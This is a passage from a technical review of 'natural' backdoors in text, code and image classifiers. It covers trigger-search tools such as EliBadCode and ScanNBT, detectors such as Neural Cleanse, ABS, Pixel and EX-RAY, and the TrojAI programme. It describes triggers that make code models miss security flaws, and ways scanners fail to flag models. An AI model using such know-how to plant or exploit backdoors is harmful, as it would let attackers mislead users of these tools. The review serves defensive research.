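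The same arithmetic applies to the 80% line for the other film review models. With two equally common labels, a trigger that does nothing scores about 50% over the whole test set, so a score of 80% means the trigger flipped about 60% of the reviews it could have flipped. With four news classes, such a trigger would score about 25% if the classes are equally common, so results above 90% are more impressive.

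The composite trigger problem also occurs in text. The search found "compelling refreshing refreshing" as a trigger that turns negative reviews positive. A person would probably still call a hostile review hostile with those words at the start, but they are words of praise, and a sentiment model is right to give them some weight. "Tomatoes" is not praise, so the model has no similar reason to give it weight, although its effect may come from the name of the review site.

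All of these searches insert words. People who plant backdoors in text models have also used invisible characters, swapped words for rare synonyms, and rewritten whole sentences in a fixed grammatical pattern or style. Tao and colleagues left natural versions of these to future work. They note that searching for rewritten-sentence triggers would require training a generator, much as it does for image triggers that alter style. The 14 models have therefore been searched for only one family of text triggers.

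### From compiled programs to source code

In *PELICAN*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2023) also searched for natural triggers in clean models that analyse compiled programs, the binary files a computer runs. A trigger can be a single machine instruction that an attacker adds to a file. Zhang and colleagues attribute these backdoors to defects in the dataset or the training process. In case studies, they also exploited two closed-source commercial tools, so natural triggers affected commercial products as well as research models.

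Chen and colleagues moved to source code and restricted their triggers to the names of variables and functions. This makes part of the definition of a backdoor much easier to check. Renaming a variable consistently does not change what the program does, so a program with a security flaw still has the flaw afterwards. The trigger therefore cannot change the correct answer for a model that looks for flaws, and researchers do not need to ask a person or choose a distance limit to confirm this.

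Chen and colleagues used six models. They fine-tuned three older ones, CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, for each of four tasks. They used versions of StarCoder and DeepSeek-Coder with about one billion parameters as downloaded, and for only one task. They used GPT-3.5 only to test whether triggers transfer from a small copy.

The four tasks and their targets are:

| Task | What the model does | Targets |
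|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | Judges whether C code has a security flaw | Flawed to sound, and the reverse |
| Code search | Ranks Python functions for a query in English | Queries containing "file" or "data" |
| Summarisation | Describes a Python function in English | "open" to "close", "read" to "write", and the reverse of each |
| Repair | Rewrites faulty Java code | "true" to "false", "==" to "!=", and the reverse of each |

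That makes 12 targets. Chen and colleagues looked for natural backdoors in 44 scenarios, covering three models on all 12 targets and two models on the four summarisation targets. None of the scenarios used GPT-3.5.

For three of the tasks they measure ASR, with a different formula from Tao and colleagues':

$$\text{ASR}=\frac{\big|\{C : M(C')=y_{target}\ \text{and}\ M(C)\neq y_{target}\}\big|}{|\{C\}|}$$

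$M$ is the model, $C$ a clean piece of code and $C'$ the same code with the trigger. The formula counts only inputs whose prediction changes to the target when the trigger is added, so a trigger that does nothing scores 0%. For summarisation and repair, where the output is text, the trigger succeeds if the output contains the target word or symbol. High percentages are harder to reach with this formula than in the image and film review tests, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

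Code search has no labels, so there they use the average normalised rank (ANR):

$$\text{ANR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{i=1}^{|Q|}\frac{\text{Rank}(Q_i,s')}{|S|}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of queries, $\text{Rank}(Q_i,s')$ is the position of the altered snippet $s'$ in the results for query $Q_i$, and $|S|$ is the length of the list of results. An ANR of 25% means the snippet is, on average, a quarter of the way down the list, and a lower ANR is better for the attacker.

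The search tool was EliBadCode, from *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), which adapts GCG to code. It limits the vocabulary to tokens that can legally form a name, then masks names in each sample to find the positions where the model is least sensitive, and places the trigger there. This placement is meant to recover planted triggers and avoid ordinary adversarial patterns, which tend to work at sensitive positions. It may be counterproductive in a search for natural triggers, since an attacker can still use a name that fools the model only at a sensitive position. The results may therefore understate what a search that included sensitive positions would find.

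### Strong triggers in one task, weak ones in two

The table gives the average over targets for each model and task:

| Task | Measure | CodeBERT | CodeT5 | UniXcoder | StarCoder | DeepSeek-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection | ASR | 37.65% | 6.39% | 68.06% | – | – |
| Code search | ANR | 27.23% | 28.06% | 26.52% | – | – |
| Summarisation | ASR | 5.80% | 13.30% | 3.64% | 5.40% | 7.10% |
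| Repair | ASR | 5.85% | 3.11% | 2.29% | – | – |

Chen and colleagues conclude that natural backdoors are "prevalent and intrinsic to these CodeLMs" (code language models). For example, in defect detection, one name made UniXcoder classify 73.82% of flawed code as sound, and another made it classify 62.30% of sound code as flawed. In all three models, the trigger for missing flaws worked better than the trigger for false alarms, and an attacker would usually want flaws to be missed.

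Most of the other results don't support it. Of the 38 scenarios that use ASR, only three have an ASR above 50%, all in defect detection, and 30 are below 10%. In summarisation and repair together, 28 of 32 are below 10%, and the highest is 22.43%. Tao and colleagues require a trigger to work on most inputs of the victim class. By that standard, the search found no natural backdoor in any model that generates text, and none in CodeT5 on any task measured by ASR.

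"Prevalent" is therefore accurate only in the weak sense that the search always found some name with an effect above zero, which a search over thousands of tokens will almost always do. The finding that larger models are no safer also has little support, because the numbers compared are all low and models of one billion parameters are far smaller than the coding assistants people use in 2026.

A trigger with a low ASR can still do damage. If one variable name makes a repair tool write "false" for "true" in 8% of cases, as happened with CodeBERT, an attacker who can submit many pieces of code will cause some bad repairs. But this is closer to an occasional error that an attacker can provoke than to a backdoor, and users deciding whether to trust a model should treat the two differently.

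The gap between tasks plausibly comes from the difference in outputs. A defect detector has only two possible answers, so a trigger just has to switch it from one to the other. A trigger for a summariser has to make the model produce one particular word out of its whole vocabulary, in a sentence that also depends on the rest of the function. In tests so far, natural triggers look common in classifiers, but it is still unclear whether they are common in models that generate text.

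### What a random name would have done

These percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how often an arbitrary name would change the output. This matters most for defect detection, where accuracy without any trigger is only 61.3% for CodeBERT, 60.4% for CodeT5 and 65.6% for UniXcoder, compared with about 50% for random guessing. These models barely meet the requirement in Tao and colleagues' definition that a backdoored model be accurate.

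A model that is unsure about most of its inputs may change many of its answers whenever a variable is renamed. If random names switched the model's answer to "sound" on 30% of flawed samples, a name found by search that did so on 57% would be much less remarkable than it appears.

Chen and colleagues compared searched triggers with randomly chosen tokens, but only for code search and summarisation, as part of their work on causes. The searched triggers clearly did better, which is reassuring for those two tasks, although the comparison used only five random tokens. They report no such comparison for defect detection, the only task where their success rates were high.

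Code search also needs a baseline, but Chen and colleagues don't report how the snippets ranked before the trigger was added. They tested snippets that started in the upper half of the results. If those snippets had been spread evenly across the upper half, their average rank would have been 25% without a trigger, and the reported values of 24% to 32% would not show that the triggers had any effect. The snippets probably started much lower, because the same measure averaged 48.7% after they retrained the models to ignore the triggers. So the triggers most likely moved snippets from around the middle of the list to about a quarter of the way down.

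A user who runs this kind of search can supply the missing baseline with little computation, by testing perhaps a hundred random names in the same positions as the trigger, with one pass of the model for each. Each name should have as many tokens as the trigger. The fair comparison is with the best random name, because the search also reports only its best result. Both should be scored on code that the search did not use.

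### When the trigger is a sensible name

Chen and colleagues give an example from code search. A developer searches for "Read credentials from file" with a tool based on CodeBERT. One of the matching snippets has a secret key written directly into the code, which is insecure. This snippet ranks sixth when one of its variables is called `path`, but second when that variable is called `filename`.

The attack takes no effort and is easy to miss because `filename` is a normal name. The name appears in 9,218 samples (3.66%) of the Python dataset, so the effect will also occur by accident.

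It's less clear that this is a fault in the model. The query contains the word "file", so a snippet with a variable called `filename` looks more relevant, and a programmer skimming the results might also rank it higher. Renaming a variable doesn't change what a program does, but names are legitimate evidence of what code is for, and a search tool is supposed to use them. Renaming is guaranteed to leave the correct answer unchanged in defect detection, but that guarantee is much weaker in code search.

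Chen and colleagues discuss a related case, the C function `strcpy`. A defect detector's reaction to it is justified because the function often causes memory errors. They reserve the term natural backdoor for a model's abnormal reliance on a feature, and accept that the boundary is not always clear. In the `filename` example, the real failure is arguably that the tool ranks code by topic, regardless of whether it is safe.

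Their other two examples are clearer errors. In one, renaming `id` to `jupyter_eid` changes StarCoder's description of a function from closing an item, which is correct, to opening a project. In the other, the name `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice` makes CodeBERT accept a flawed piece of C code.

Chen and colleagues claim that ordinary users can set off natural triggers by accident. To support this, they searched GitHub for files that contain all the parts of each name, and found about 27,100 C files for the long one. But those parts can appear in different places in a file, while the model was reacting to all five in a single name. One of the five, "Choice", never occurs in the dataset the model learned from. Accidental activation is therefore a realistic worry for `filename` but unlikely for the long name.

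### ScanNBT

EliBadCode tries to find the best trigger for each target, which is reasonable when an attacker has planted exactly one. A clean model may have many natural triggers, and a user needs to find more than one to judge how vulnerable the model is. Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on EliBadCode, built ScanNBT to find multiple natural triggers.

ScanNBT starts from a random trigger of fixed length and improves it by the same kind of swaps, measuring the ASR after each one. If ten swaps in a row bring no improvement, it treats the search as stuck, stores the best trigger so far and bans all of that trigger's tokens. It then restarts from a new random trigger made from the remaining tokens. After a set number of rounds, it returns the stored triggers and moves on to the next target.

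Chen and colleagues compared the two tools on CodeBERT. They measured diversity with Distinct-1, the number of different tokens in all the triggers divided by the total number of tokens. A value of 1 means that no token appears twice. These are four of the 12 targets:

| Target | Success, EliBadCode | Success, ScanNBT | Distinct-1, EliBadCode | Distinct-1, ScanNBT | Time, EliBadCode | Time, ScanNBT |
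|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed to sound | 32.46% | 35.88% | 0.21 | 0.93 | 15 min | 15 min |
| Search for "data" (ANR) | 34.24% | 32.28% | 0.17 | 0.67 | 13 min | 13 min |
| Summary, "open" to "close" | 7.00% | 6.71% | 0.37 | 0.48 | 3 h 54 min | 3 h 51 min |
| Repair, "==" to "!=" | 5.34% | 4.67% | 0.18 | 0.88 | 5 h 8 min | 5 h 50 min |

The two tools take about the same time and find triggers of about the same strength. Averaged over the targets, ScanNBT is slightly ahead in defect detection (22.03% against 20.86%), summarisation (7.39% against 6.84%) and code search (an ANR of 33.21% against 36.00%, where lower is better). Differences this small could easily come from the random starting points.

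ScanNBT's rules nearly guarantee its large gain in diversity, because later rounds cannot use a token that is already in a stored trigger. This means a token can repeat only within a single trigger, so a high Distinct-1 score is weak evidence about the model. Success rates are better evidence, and they held up as the list of banned tokens grew. Many different names seem to hide a flaw from CodeBERT about equally well, so blocking one of them would achieve little.

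ScanNBT also stores the best trigger from every round, whether or not it works, so it returns a full list of triggers even for a model with no real weakness. A user has to set a minimum success rate beforehand, and the random baseline is the obvious source for it.

A simplified version of ScanNBT stops at the first stall instead of restarting. On the flawed-to-sound target, it averaged 34.25% in under four minutes, a quarter of the time the full version took. It is a sensible first check, and the full version can be reserved for models that show a strong trigger.

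The comparison also suggests that results can vary from run to run. In the main study, EliBadCode found a trigger that made CodeBERT flag sound code as faulty in 18.12% of samples. In the comparison with ScanNBT, the same tool on the same task found one effective trigger, which succeeded on 9.26%. Greedy searches often find different triggers on different runs, so an auditor should run one several times before calling a model safe.

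### Triggers in the structure of code

None of these tools can look for a trigger that lies in how a program is written. A `for` loop where a `while` loop would do, an indentation style, or a block of code that never runs might each push a model towards one answer. Attackers have already used code that never runs to trigger planted backdoors, so it is reasonable to suspect that natural triggers of this kind exist.

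Structural triggers in code are harder to search for than words. A search can swap names freely and follow its gradient estimates, because the program still works with any legal name. A change to the structure has to leave a program that parses, passes its type checks and compiles. Most single-token swaps would break it, and no gradient leads from one valid structure to another. Chen and colleagues suggest that future tools could represent a program as a graph of its syntax, control flow and data flow, and look for parts of the graph that appear unusually often with one label, but they have not built such a tool.

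Until somebody does, a user can test particular edits by hand, for example by adding the same unused loop to a few hundred samples and counting how many of the model's answers change. This needs no gradients and works on any model, but it covers only the edits the user thought of.

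## How much scanners built for injected backdoors find

People who download a model are more likely to run a published backdoor scanner than to write their own search for natural triggers, and most published scanners target planted backdoors. Tao and colleagues ran three of these scanners, Neural Cleanse, ABS and Pixel, on the classifiers they had downloaded. All three use trigger inversion, which can find natural triggers as well as planted ones. But each can search for only certain forms of trigger, and a user who reads only the final verdict may never learn what the scanner found.

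### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, reasoned that poisoning gives a classifier a shortcut. Normally it takes a large change to make a model label images of every class "stop sign". In a poisoned model, adding the attacker's trigger is enough. The smallest change that works for the attacker's label can therefore be no larger than the trigger, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice will have picked a small one. Wang and colleagues write this as

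$$\delta_{\forall\to t}\le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\neq t}\delta_{\forall\to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall\to t}$ is the smallest change that moves images of every class to label $t$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the trigger. The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works on every image, because the trigger is itself such a change. The right-hand one is an assumption: no other label has a trigger nearly as small. Natural backdoors for other labels would make it false.

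The scanner treats each label in turn as the possible target and searches for a patch, using the same mask $m$ and pattern $\delta$ as the patch formula for image classifiers:

$$\min_{m,\delta}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f(x'),y_t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

In this formula, $x'$ is the image with the patch on it, and $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, used as a measure of the patch's size. The program adjusts the weight $\lambda$ during the search so that the patch still produces the target label on more than 99% of the images. For a ten-class model, the search produces ten patches, each roughly the smallest that almost always produces its label.

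Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six poisoned models that recognise digits, traffic signs or faces, and on their clean counterparts. It flagged all six poisoned models and none of the clean ones. In a poisoned face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, it also marked 23 labels that nobody had poisoned. They say that these labels were easier to reach than the rest, and that a user would want to know about them. So Neural Cleanse found something like natural backdoors in its first published tests.

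The search returns at most one patch per label, though. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers in a traffic-sign model, each in a different position but all leading to the same label, one run found only one of them. The patch it returns may also not be one the attacker planted. For a face model poisoned with a square covering 7% of the picture, the search returned a patch less than a tenth of that size, in a different place. A clean model may have many natural triggers for the same label, and a single run would find only one.

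The basic version also looks only for universal triggers. To find a label-specific trigger, Wang and colleagues suggest running the search separately for every pair of victim and target labels. This takes little compute for a ten-class model, which has 90 pairs, but the 1,283-label face model has about 1.6 million. The basic search of that model took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours in total. At the same speed, searching every pair would take around nine months.

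For models with many labels, Wang and colleagues shorten the scan by stopping each label's search early, then finishing it only for the 100 labels with the smallest patches so far and another 100 chosen at random. This reduces the scan of the face model to 1.3 hours, and it works well if a single label stands far apart from the others. Someone looking for natural triggers, however, would have no finished patch for more than a thousand labels.

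### From trigger sizes to a verdict

Neural Cleanse decides whether a model is poisoned by comparing the sizes of its patches. Write $s_i$ for the size of the patch for label $i$ and $\tilde{s}$ for the median size. The anomaly index of label $i$ is

$$a_i=\frac{|s_i-\tilde{s}|}{1.4826\times\text{median}_j\,|s_j-\tilde{s}|}$$

The denominator measures how far a typical patch's size is from the median size. The constant 1.4826 puts this distance on the same scale as a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The scanner flags any label whose patch is smaller than the median and whose index is above 2.

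Suppose a ten-class model has patches of 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112 pixels. The median is 101, so the smallest patch is 81 pixels below it. The median distance of the ten patches from 101 is 6.5, which becomes 9.6 after multiplying by the constant. The smallest patch has an index of 81 divided by 9.6, or about 8.4, so the scanner flags the model.

The table repeats this calculation for three more invented models:

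| Model | Patch sizes for its ten classes | Median | Denominator | Index of smallest patch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One weak class | 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110, 112 | 101 | 9.6 | 8.4 | Flagged |
| Every class weak | 18, 19, 20, 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 26 | 21.5 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Passed |
| Half the classes weak | 20, 22, 24, 26, 28, 95, 100, 105, 110, 112 | 61.5 | 57.8 | 0.7 | Passed |
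| No weak class, similar sizes | 85, 98, 99, 100, 100, 101, 101, 102, 103, 104 | 100.5 | 2.2 | 7.0 | Flagged |

The second model would be the easiest to attack. All its classes have triggers about as small as that of the first model's single weak class, so none stands out and the scanner passes the model. The last model needs a patch of at least 85 pixels for any label, but the scanner flags it because the other patches are so close in size that the smallest one stands out. The index measures how much one class differs from the others, which is a reasonable sign of tampering but a poor measure of how easy a model is to fool.

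Wang and colleagues state that the test assumes most labels are free of backdoors, because an attacker who planted many would risk being caught. Nobody plants natural backdoors, so there is no similar reason to expect only a few of them in a model.

They also show what happens when the assumption fails. In a traffic-sign model with 43 labels, the outlier test became unreliable once they had poisoned more than eight. In a digit model with ten labels, it worked with up to three poisoned. The failure was in the outlier test, not the trigger inversion, which still recovered a correct trigger for every poisoned label in the traffic-sign model. All of those triggers were smaller than the ones for the other labels.

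A single large trigger can also escape detection. In the same traffic-sign task, when the planted square was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, the patch recovered for the target label was as big as those for ordinary labels. The largest detectable trigger covered 18% of the picture for the digit model and 39% for the large face model, where reaching an unpoisoned label takes a bigger change.

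Many real clean models may be closer to the second or third row of the table than to the first, though it is hard to say. In their preprint, Tao and colleagues tried five or six of the ten labels on each CIFAR-10 model and report that almost all the universal patches worked more than 80% of the time. So in a typical model, several labels were easy to reach with a patch within their size limit. However, these results are success rates, while the outlier test compares sizes. The clean models that Wang and colleagues tested all passed, but a model can pass either because it has no weak class or because it has many.

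The threshold of 2 is less firm than Wang and colleagues suggest. They say that a label above it has a more than 95% probability of being an outlier. If patch sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2.3% of the labels in a clean model would be far enough below the median to be flagged. About one in five clean ten-class models would then have at least one flagged label, and a clean model with 1,283 labels would have around 29. The clean face model of that size had none, so patch sizes evidently don't follow a normal distribution, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. It would therefore be a mistake to read the index as a probability.

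A user can avoid most of these problems by looking at the patches as well as the verdict. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender inspect recovered triggers by eye when many labels may be poisoned. For natural backdoors, the user should also set a size limit in advance, as Tao and colleagues do, and test every patch below it on images that the scanner did not use. This takes little extra computation because the scanner has already found the patches, which is the slow part.

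### ABS and Pixel

ABS, short for "artificial brain stimulation", looks for suspicious neurons before it searches for a trigger. As Tao and colleagues describe it, the scanner artificially raises the activation of neurons and treats a neuron as suspicious if this pushes many different images to the same label. It then inverts a patch that uses the suspicious neurons and rounds each value in the mask to 0 or 1, so that the patch either replaces a pixel or leaves it unchanged.

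This can only work if a backdoor acts through a few neurons that can change the output by themselves. Experiments on poisoned models provide good evidence for that. Gu and colleagues found neurons in their traffic-sign networks that became active only when the trigger was present. Wang and colleagues switched off every neuron in a late layer except the 1% that responded most to the trigger, and the attack still worked. But to disable the backdoor in one model, they had to remove nearly 30% of that layer's neurons. They attributed this to redundancy, since other neurons can carry the trigger's effect when the strongest ones are gone.

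The assumption seems less likely to hold for natural backdoors, which Tao and colleagues attribute to features the model learned from ordinary training data. A clean bird classifier presumably has neurons that respond to feathers, and increasing the activation of one of them might push a photograph of a car towards "bird". ABS could then find a natural trigger through that neuron, even though nobody had compromised it. But if a natural trigger has a small effect on each of many neurons, none of them may stand out enough for ABS to follow up.

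Pixel, which the preprint calls DualTanh, focuses on how to measure a patch's size. Neural Cleanse adds up the mask's values instead of counting pixels. The sum is the same for ten pixels that are fully replaced and a hundred that are each 10% replaced, so the search may settle on a faint pattern spread over a large area.

Pixel describes the change to each pixel with two quantities, one for making it brighter and one for making it darker, instead of using a mask. It passes both through tanh, an S-shaped function that is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. Pixels therefore tend to end up either almost unchanged or changed a lot, and the search can estimate how many have changed while still having a gradient to follow. Pixel assumes that the trigger makes the same changes to the same limited set of pixels in every image, but it needs no assumption about neurons.

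Several people who worked on the natural backdoor study also worked on ABS and Pixel, and Tao is the lead author of the paper that introduced Pixel. So a lack of expertise is unlikely to explain why these two scanners did badly.

### Twenty-four, 53 and 65 out of 315

| Scanner | What it assumes about a backdoor | Natural backdoors found | Ratio to 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | One label, or a few, has a much smaller patch than the rest | 24 | 7.6% |
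| ABS | A few neurons can force the output | 53 | 16.8% |
| Pixel | The trigger changes a limited number of pixels in a fixed way | 65 | 20.6% |

The three scanners found only patch triggers, while Tao and colleagues found 315 triggers across all four classes of image trigger with their own search. They conclude that none of the scanners "can provide a good coverage". That is right if the aim is to find every kind of trigger in their catalogue, but the percentages are easy to misread.

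The 315 come from only one sampled search. If the true number is much larger, a scanner that finds 65 covers far less than 20.6% of it. The percentage also just divides one count by the other. Tao and colleagues don't say how many of the 65 were among the 315, so Pixel may have found some patches that their search missed.

A bigger problem is that most of the 315 were probably in forms that these scanners cannot represent. Neural Cleanse searches for one fixed mask and one fixed pattern, so it cannot find triggers that use a different patch for each photograph or a filter that recolours each picture according to its content.

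A fairer test of the search methods would compare them on patches alone. Tao and colleagues do not say how many of the 315 were patches, but we can make a rough guess. If each of the 40 image classifiers counted at most once for a universal patch and at most once for a label-specific one, there would be at most 80 patches, and Pixel's 65 would be at least 81% of them.

That way of counting is only a guess, but counting every success separately fits the total of 315 badly. Tao and colleagues tried at least five universal targets and three label pairs on each model, or at least 320 patch searches in all. Almost all the universal patches on CIFAR-10 models worked well, so patches alone might have come close to 315 and left very few for the other ten kinds of trigger. It is therefore quite possible that Pixel is good at finding natural patches and that its low percentage mostly reflects the other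 kinds of trigger in the total.

Neural Cleanse may also have missed some patches because of its settings. Its published version adjusts the search until a patch works on more than 99% of the images, but the best universal patch that Tao and colleagues found on any CIFAR-10 model worked on 95.54% of the test set. Reaching 99% may require a patch that exceeds their size limit, even if a smaller one would have worked on 90% of the images. They don't say which settings they used, so this is only a possible explanation.

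The preprint's appendix describes using the scanners to construct triggers and then measuring how often those triggers worked. The three numbers, 24, 53 and 65, are therefore also not counts of flagged models, and they don't show how often a user would see a warning. In ordinary use, Neural Cleanse would next run its outlier test, and some of the models behind the 24 triggers would probably have passed. It can also flag a clean model because one class is somewhat weaker than the rest.

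Results on text models support the idea that a trigger's form matters more than its origin. PICCOLO and DBS, which between them found a strong trigger in each of the 14 text classifiers, were also built to find injected backdoors. Their searches covered inserted words, the only form of trigger that both can represent. They would score very well in a comparison like the one for images, but only because the total used for comparison would come from their own searches.

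Some methods for finding planted triggers miss natural ones, even those of the form they search for. Tao and colleagues tried a method by Sun and others that smooths a poisoned model's output and then looks for a pattern resembling the planted trigger. Sun's paper states that the method does not break clean classifiers, and on a clean ImageNet model, the triggers it produced worked on only about 2% of images. This should mean fewer false alarms when checking whether a model has been poisoned, but it makes the method useless for checking whether an attacker can fool the model with a sticker.

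### The TrojAI programme

The comparison on downloaded models covers three scanners for image classifiers. The US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) tested a much wider range of detectors in its Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) programme, which it announced in 2019 and started in 2020. According to Reese and colleagues, the programme's original goal was to detect deliberately altered models. A second phase, from 2022, added more kinds of model and the task of removing backdoors.

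TrojAI's detectors had to work on finished models, without control over their training. IARPA chose this focus with purchased and downloaded models in mind. Research teams from universities and companies wrote the detectors, separate evaluation teams tested them on withheld models, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard. The test models included image classifiers, text models, game-playing agents and models for cybersecurity. The evaluators made backdoors by training models on poisoned data, changing weights directly and altering a network's architecture.

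Two approaches to detection emerged, trigger inversion and weight analysis. Trigger inversion did especially well as the models grew larger. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues report that it is fast and works best on smaller models when there is a reference set to compare with. It does much worse on large and complex models because the traces of a backdoor become too faint to separate from ordinary variation.

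A weight analysis that learns from reference models needs some that are labeled clean. If natural backdoors are as common as Tao and colleagues found, many of the models labeled clean contain some, and the detector learns to treat them as a normal part of a clean model. A good score on a test that uses the same kind of labels is no evidence that the detector can find natural backdoors, and may even mean that it has learned to classify models with them as clean.

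Weight analysis also doesn't give the user a trigger, so a report of a 70% chance of tampering comes with no pattern to test on a photograph. Trigger inversion returns a pattern that anyone can try on new images. If the pattern works, the model has a weakness, even if the scanner classifies the model as clean. Trigger inversion is the better choice for a user who is worried about natural backdoors and has enough computing time.

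TrojAI's goal could also lead teams to build inversion detectors that don't report natural backdoors. If the correct answer for an untampered model is "clean", a detector that reports a strong natural trigger in it has made an error. A team can improve its score by raising a threshold or adding a filter until such reports disappear. Reese and colleagues did study natural triggers in their own right, and later examined clean image models that detectors had flagged. But a user who takes a detector from a contest like this should check whether it still outputs the triggers it found in models it labeled clean.

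Reese and colleagues also discussed detector overfitting in their analysis of the contests. If the organisers trained their poisoned models slightly differently from their clean ones, a detector that learns from example models could pick up that difference instead of signs of a backdoor. It would still score well on new models made in the same way, including ones the evaluators had held back. A model from a public repository may have been trained with quite different code, so the contest score is a doubtful guide to how well the detector would work on it.

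Reese and colleagues found a related problem when TrojAI moved from one field to another. Techniques that work for images often fail for language because the data and the structure of the models differ. The general idea usually carried over, but adapting it took the teams a lot of work. Trigger inversion, for example, needs a different kind of search for words than for pixels. A scanner's results on photographs are therefore weak evidence that it will work on a source-code model, even if its documentation says that it works on neural networks in general.

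## How to tell an injected backdoor from a natural one

When a scanner finds a patch that makes a downloaded model give the wrong label, and the user confirms that it works on new images, the user still has to decide whether somebody put the backdoor there. If so, the publisher is untrustworthy and the model may contain other backdoors that the scan missed. A natural backdoor is still a weakness, but many of the alternative models probably have one too.

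Neither size nor success rate reliably distinguishes an injected trigger from a natural one. A natural trigger can be smaller than an injected one, as the VGG16 patch is, and injected triggers vary widely in size. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) measured the triggers in 276 models that the TrojAI organisers had poisoned with coloured polygons, and found sizes from 85 to 3,200 pixels. Injected triggers can also be weaker than natural ones. Reese and colleagues describe a 2024 competition whose organisers planted 16 backdoors in one ImageNet model. Eight of the triggers were everyday objects such as a fork or a potted plant, and they worked on only 17.6% to 42.8% of images, a far lower success rate than that of the natural VGG16 patch.

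### Comparing the trigger with the difference between two classes

EX-RAY is a program that checks whether a trigger found by another scanner is natural. It assumes that a natural trigger works by supplying features of the target class. For example, a 25-by-25-pixel patch in the corner of hummingbird photographs made a clean ImageNet model label 78% of them "junco", another kind of bird. The enlarged patch shows something like a junco's eye and beak. A planted trigger need not resemble the target class, because it works through the link that the poisoned data created between the trigger and the target label.

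The program examines one of the network's later layers, whose output is a set of feature maps, each recording where in the image one feature occurs. Write $a(x)$ for the feature maps of image $x$, and $r$ for the rest of the network, which turns them into a label. The program looks for a mask $M$ with one number between 0 and 1 for each feature map, such that

$$r\big((1-M)\odot a(x_v)+M\odot a(x_t)\big)=y_t$$

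$$r\big((1-M)\odot a(x_t)+M\odot a(x_v)\big)=y_v$$

where $x_v$ is an image of the victim class and $x_t$ an image of the target class. Copying the selected features from the target image into the victim image has to change the label to the target, and copying them the other way has to change it back.

The search starts with every entry of $M$ at 1. This swaps all the features, so it meets both conditions as long as the model classifies the two images correctly. Using many pairs of images at once, the search then reduces the sum of the entries as far as it can without breaking either condition. The result, $M_1$, marks the features that separate the two classes.

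EX-RAY then repeats the search with victim images that do and don't carry the trigger. This second mask, $M_2$, marks the features through which the trigger acts. The trigger counts as natural if the two masks overlap enough:

$$\frac{\sum_i \min(M_{1,i},\,M_{2,i})}{\min\big(\sum_i M_{1,i},\ \sum_i M_{2,i}\big)}>\beta$$

Suppose a layer has five feature maps and $M_1$ is (1, 0, 1, 0.5, 0). If $M_2$ is (1, 0, 0.8, 0, 0.2), the overlap is 1.8 divided by 2, or 0.9, and the trigger looks natural. If $M_2$ is (0, 1, 0, 0.5, 1), the overlap is 0.5 divided by 2.5, or 0.2, and the trigger looks planted.

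With only a few clean images, the search may return different masks even for a natural trigger. Liu and colleagues therefore added a check that exchanges the masks, using $M_1$ to swap features between images with and without the trigger, and $M_2$ to swap them between the two classes. If the labels change as intended more than 80% of the time in all four cases, the trigger also counts as natural. EX-RAY reports a model as clean if every trigger found in it is natural.

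Copying in both directions matters because a trigger can also work by hiding features of the victim class. In one clean model, a trigger resembled the symbol on the target sign, but the masks shared only one entry when they had to work in just one direction. They overlapped heavily when they had to work in both.

### Fewer false alarms and fewer detections

Liu and colleagues tested EX-RAY as a filter on the output of ABS, the scanner that looks for suspicious neurons. The table gives results for three TrojAI rounds:

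| Round and trigger | Clean models flagged, ABS alone | Clean models flagged, with EX-RAY | Poisoned models caught, ABS alone | Poisoned models caught, with EX-RAY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, polygon | 218 of 552 | 19 | 254 of 276 | 198 |
| 2, photo filter | 293 of 552 | 32 | 260 of 276 | 204 |
| 3, polygon | 208 of 504 | 46 | 235 of 252 | 200 |
| 3, photo filter | 334 of 504 | 39 | 213 of 252 | 149 |
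| 4, polygon | 355 of 504 | 53 | 137 of 143 | 105 |
| 4, photo filter | 376 of 504 | 46 | 331 of 361 | 242 |

EX-RAY cut false alarms by 78% to 91%, but it also dismissed 15% to 30% of the poisoned models that ABS had caught. Liu and colleagues consider this loss small, but a user worried mainly about tampering would find it hard to accept. Their headline figure of up to 100% fewer false alarms comes from a test with only 17 clean ImageNet models, where false alarms fell from seven to zero.

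They had also set ABS to look for large triggers, so that it would miss few poisoned models and produce many false alarms for EX-RAY to remove. Results on test models whose labels only the organisers knew are better evidence. The measure was the chance that a detector ranks a random poisoned model above a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. ABS alone scored 0.736, 0.822 and 0.549 in the three rounds, compared with about 0.90 in each round with EX-RAY.

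EX-RAY's benefit depends on the scanner that supplies the triggers. With Neural Cleanse, it reduced false alarms from 332 to 73 among 552 clean models, but also reduced correct detections from 180 to 127. A more accurate detector from another contest team had flagged only 17 of 158 clean models. EX-RAY reduced that to nine and lost one correct detection. It added an average of 95 seconds per model to the 337 seconds ABS took.

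EX-RAY also helps with very large triggers, such as composite ones. When Liu and colleagues let ABS search for triggers that large, it flagged all 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. EX-RAY reduced these false positives to four and still flagged all five poisoned models. It dismissed a trigger for the label "dog" that was full of dog features, but kept one for "bird" that contained car wheels. The wheels were there because the attacker had used cars and airplanes.

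### Where the comparison fails

The comparison can produce both false positives and false negatives. In one clean model, the two classes were so similar that almost any perturbation changed the model's prediction from one to the other. ABS returned a pattern that looked like neither class, and EX-RAY classified it as a planted trigger. In one poisoned model, the classes differed mainly in the sign's border, which was red in one and white in the other. The planted trigger was a red polygon, and EX-RAY classified it as natural.

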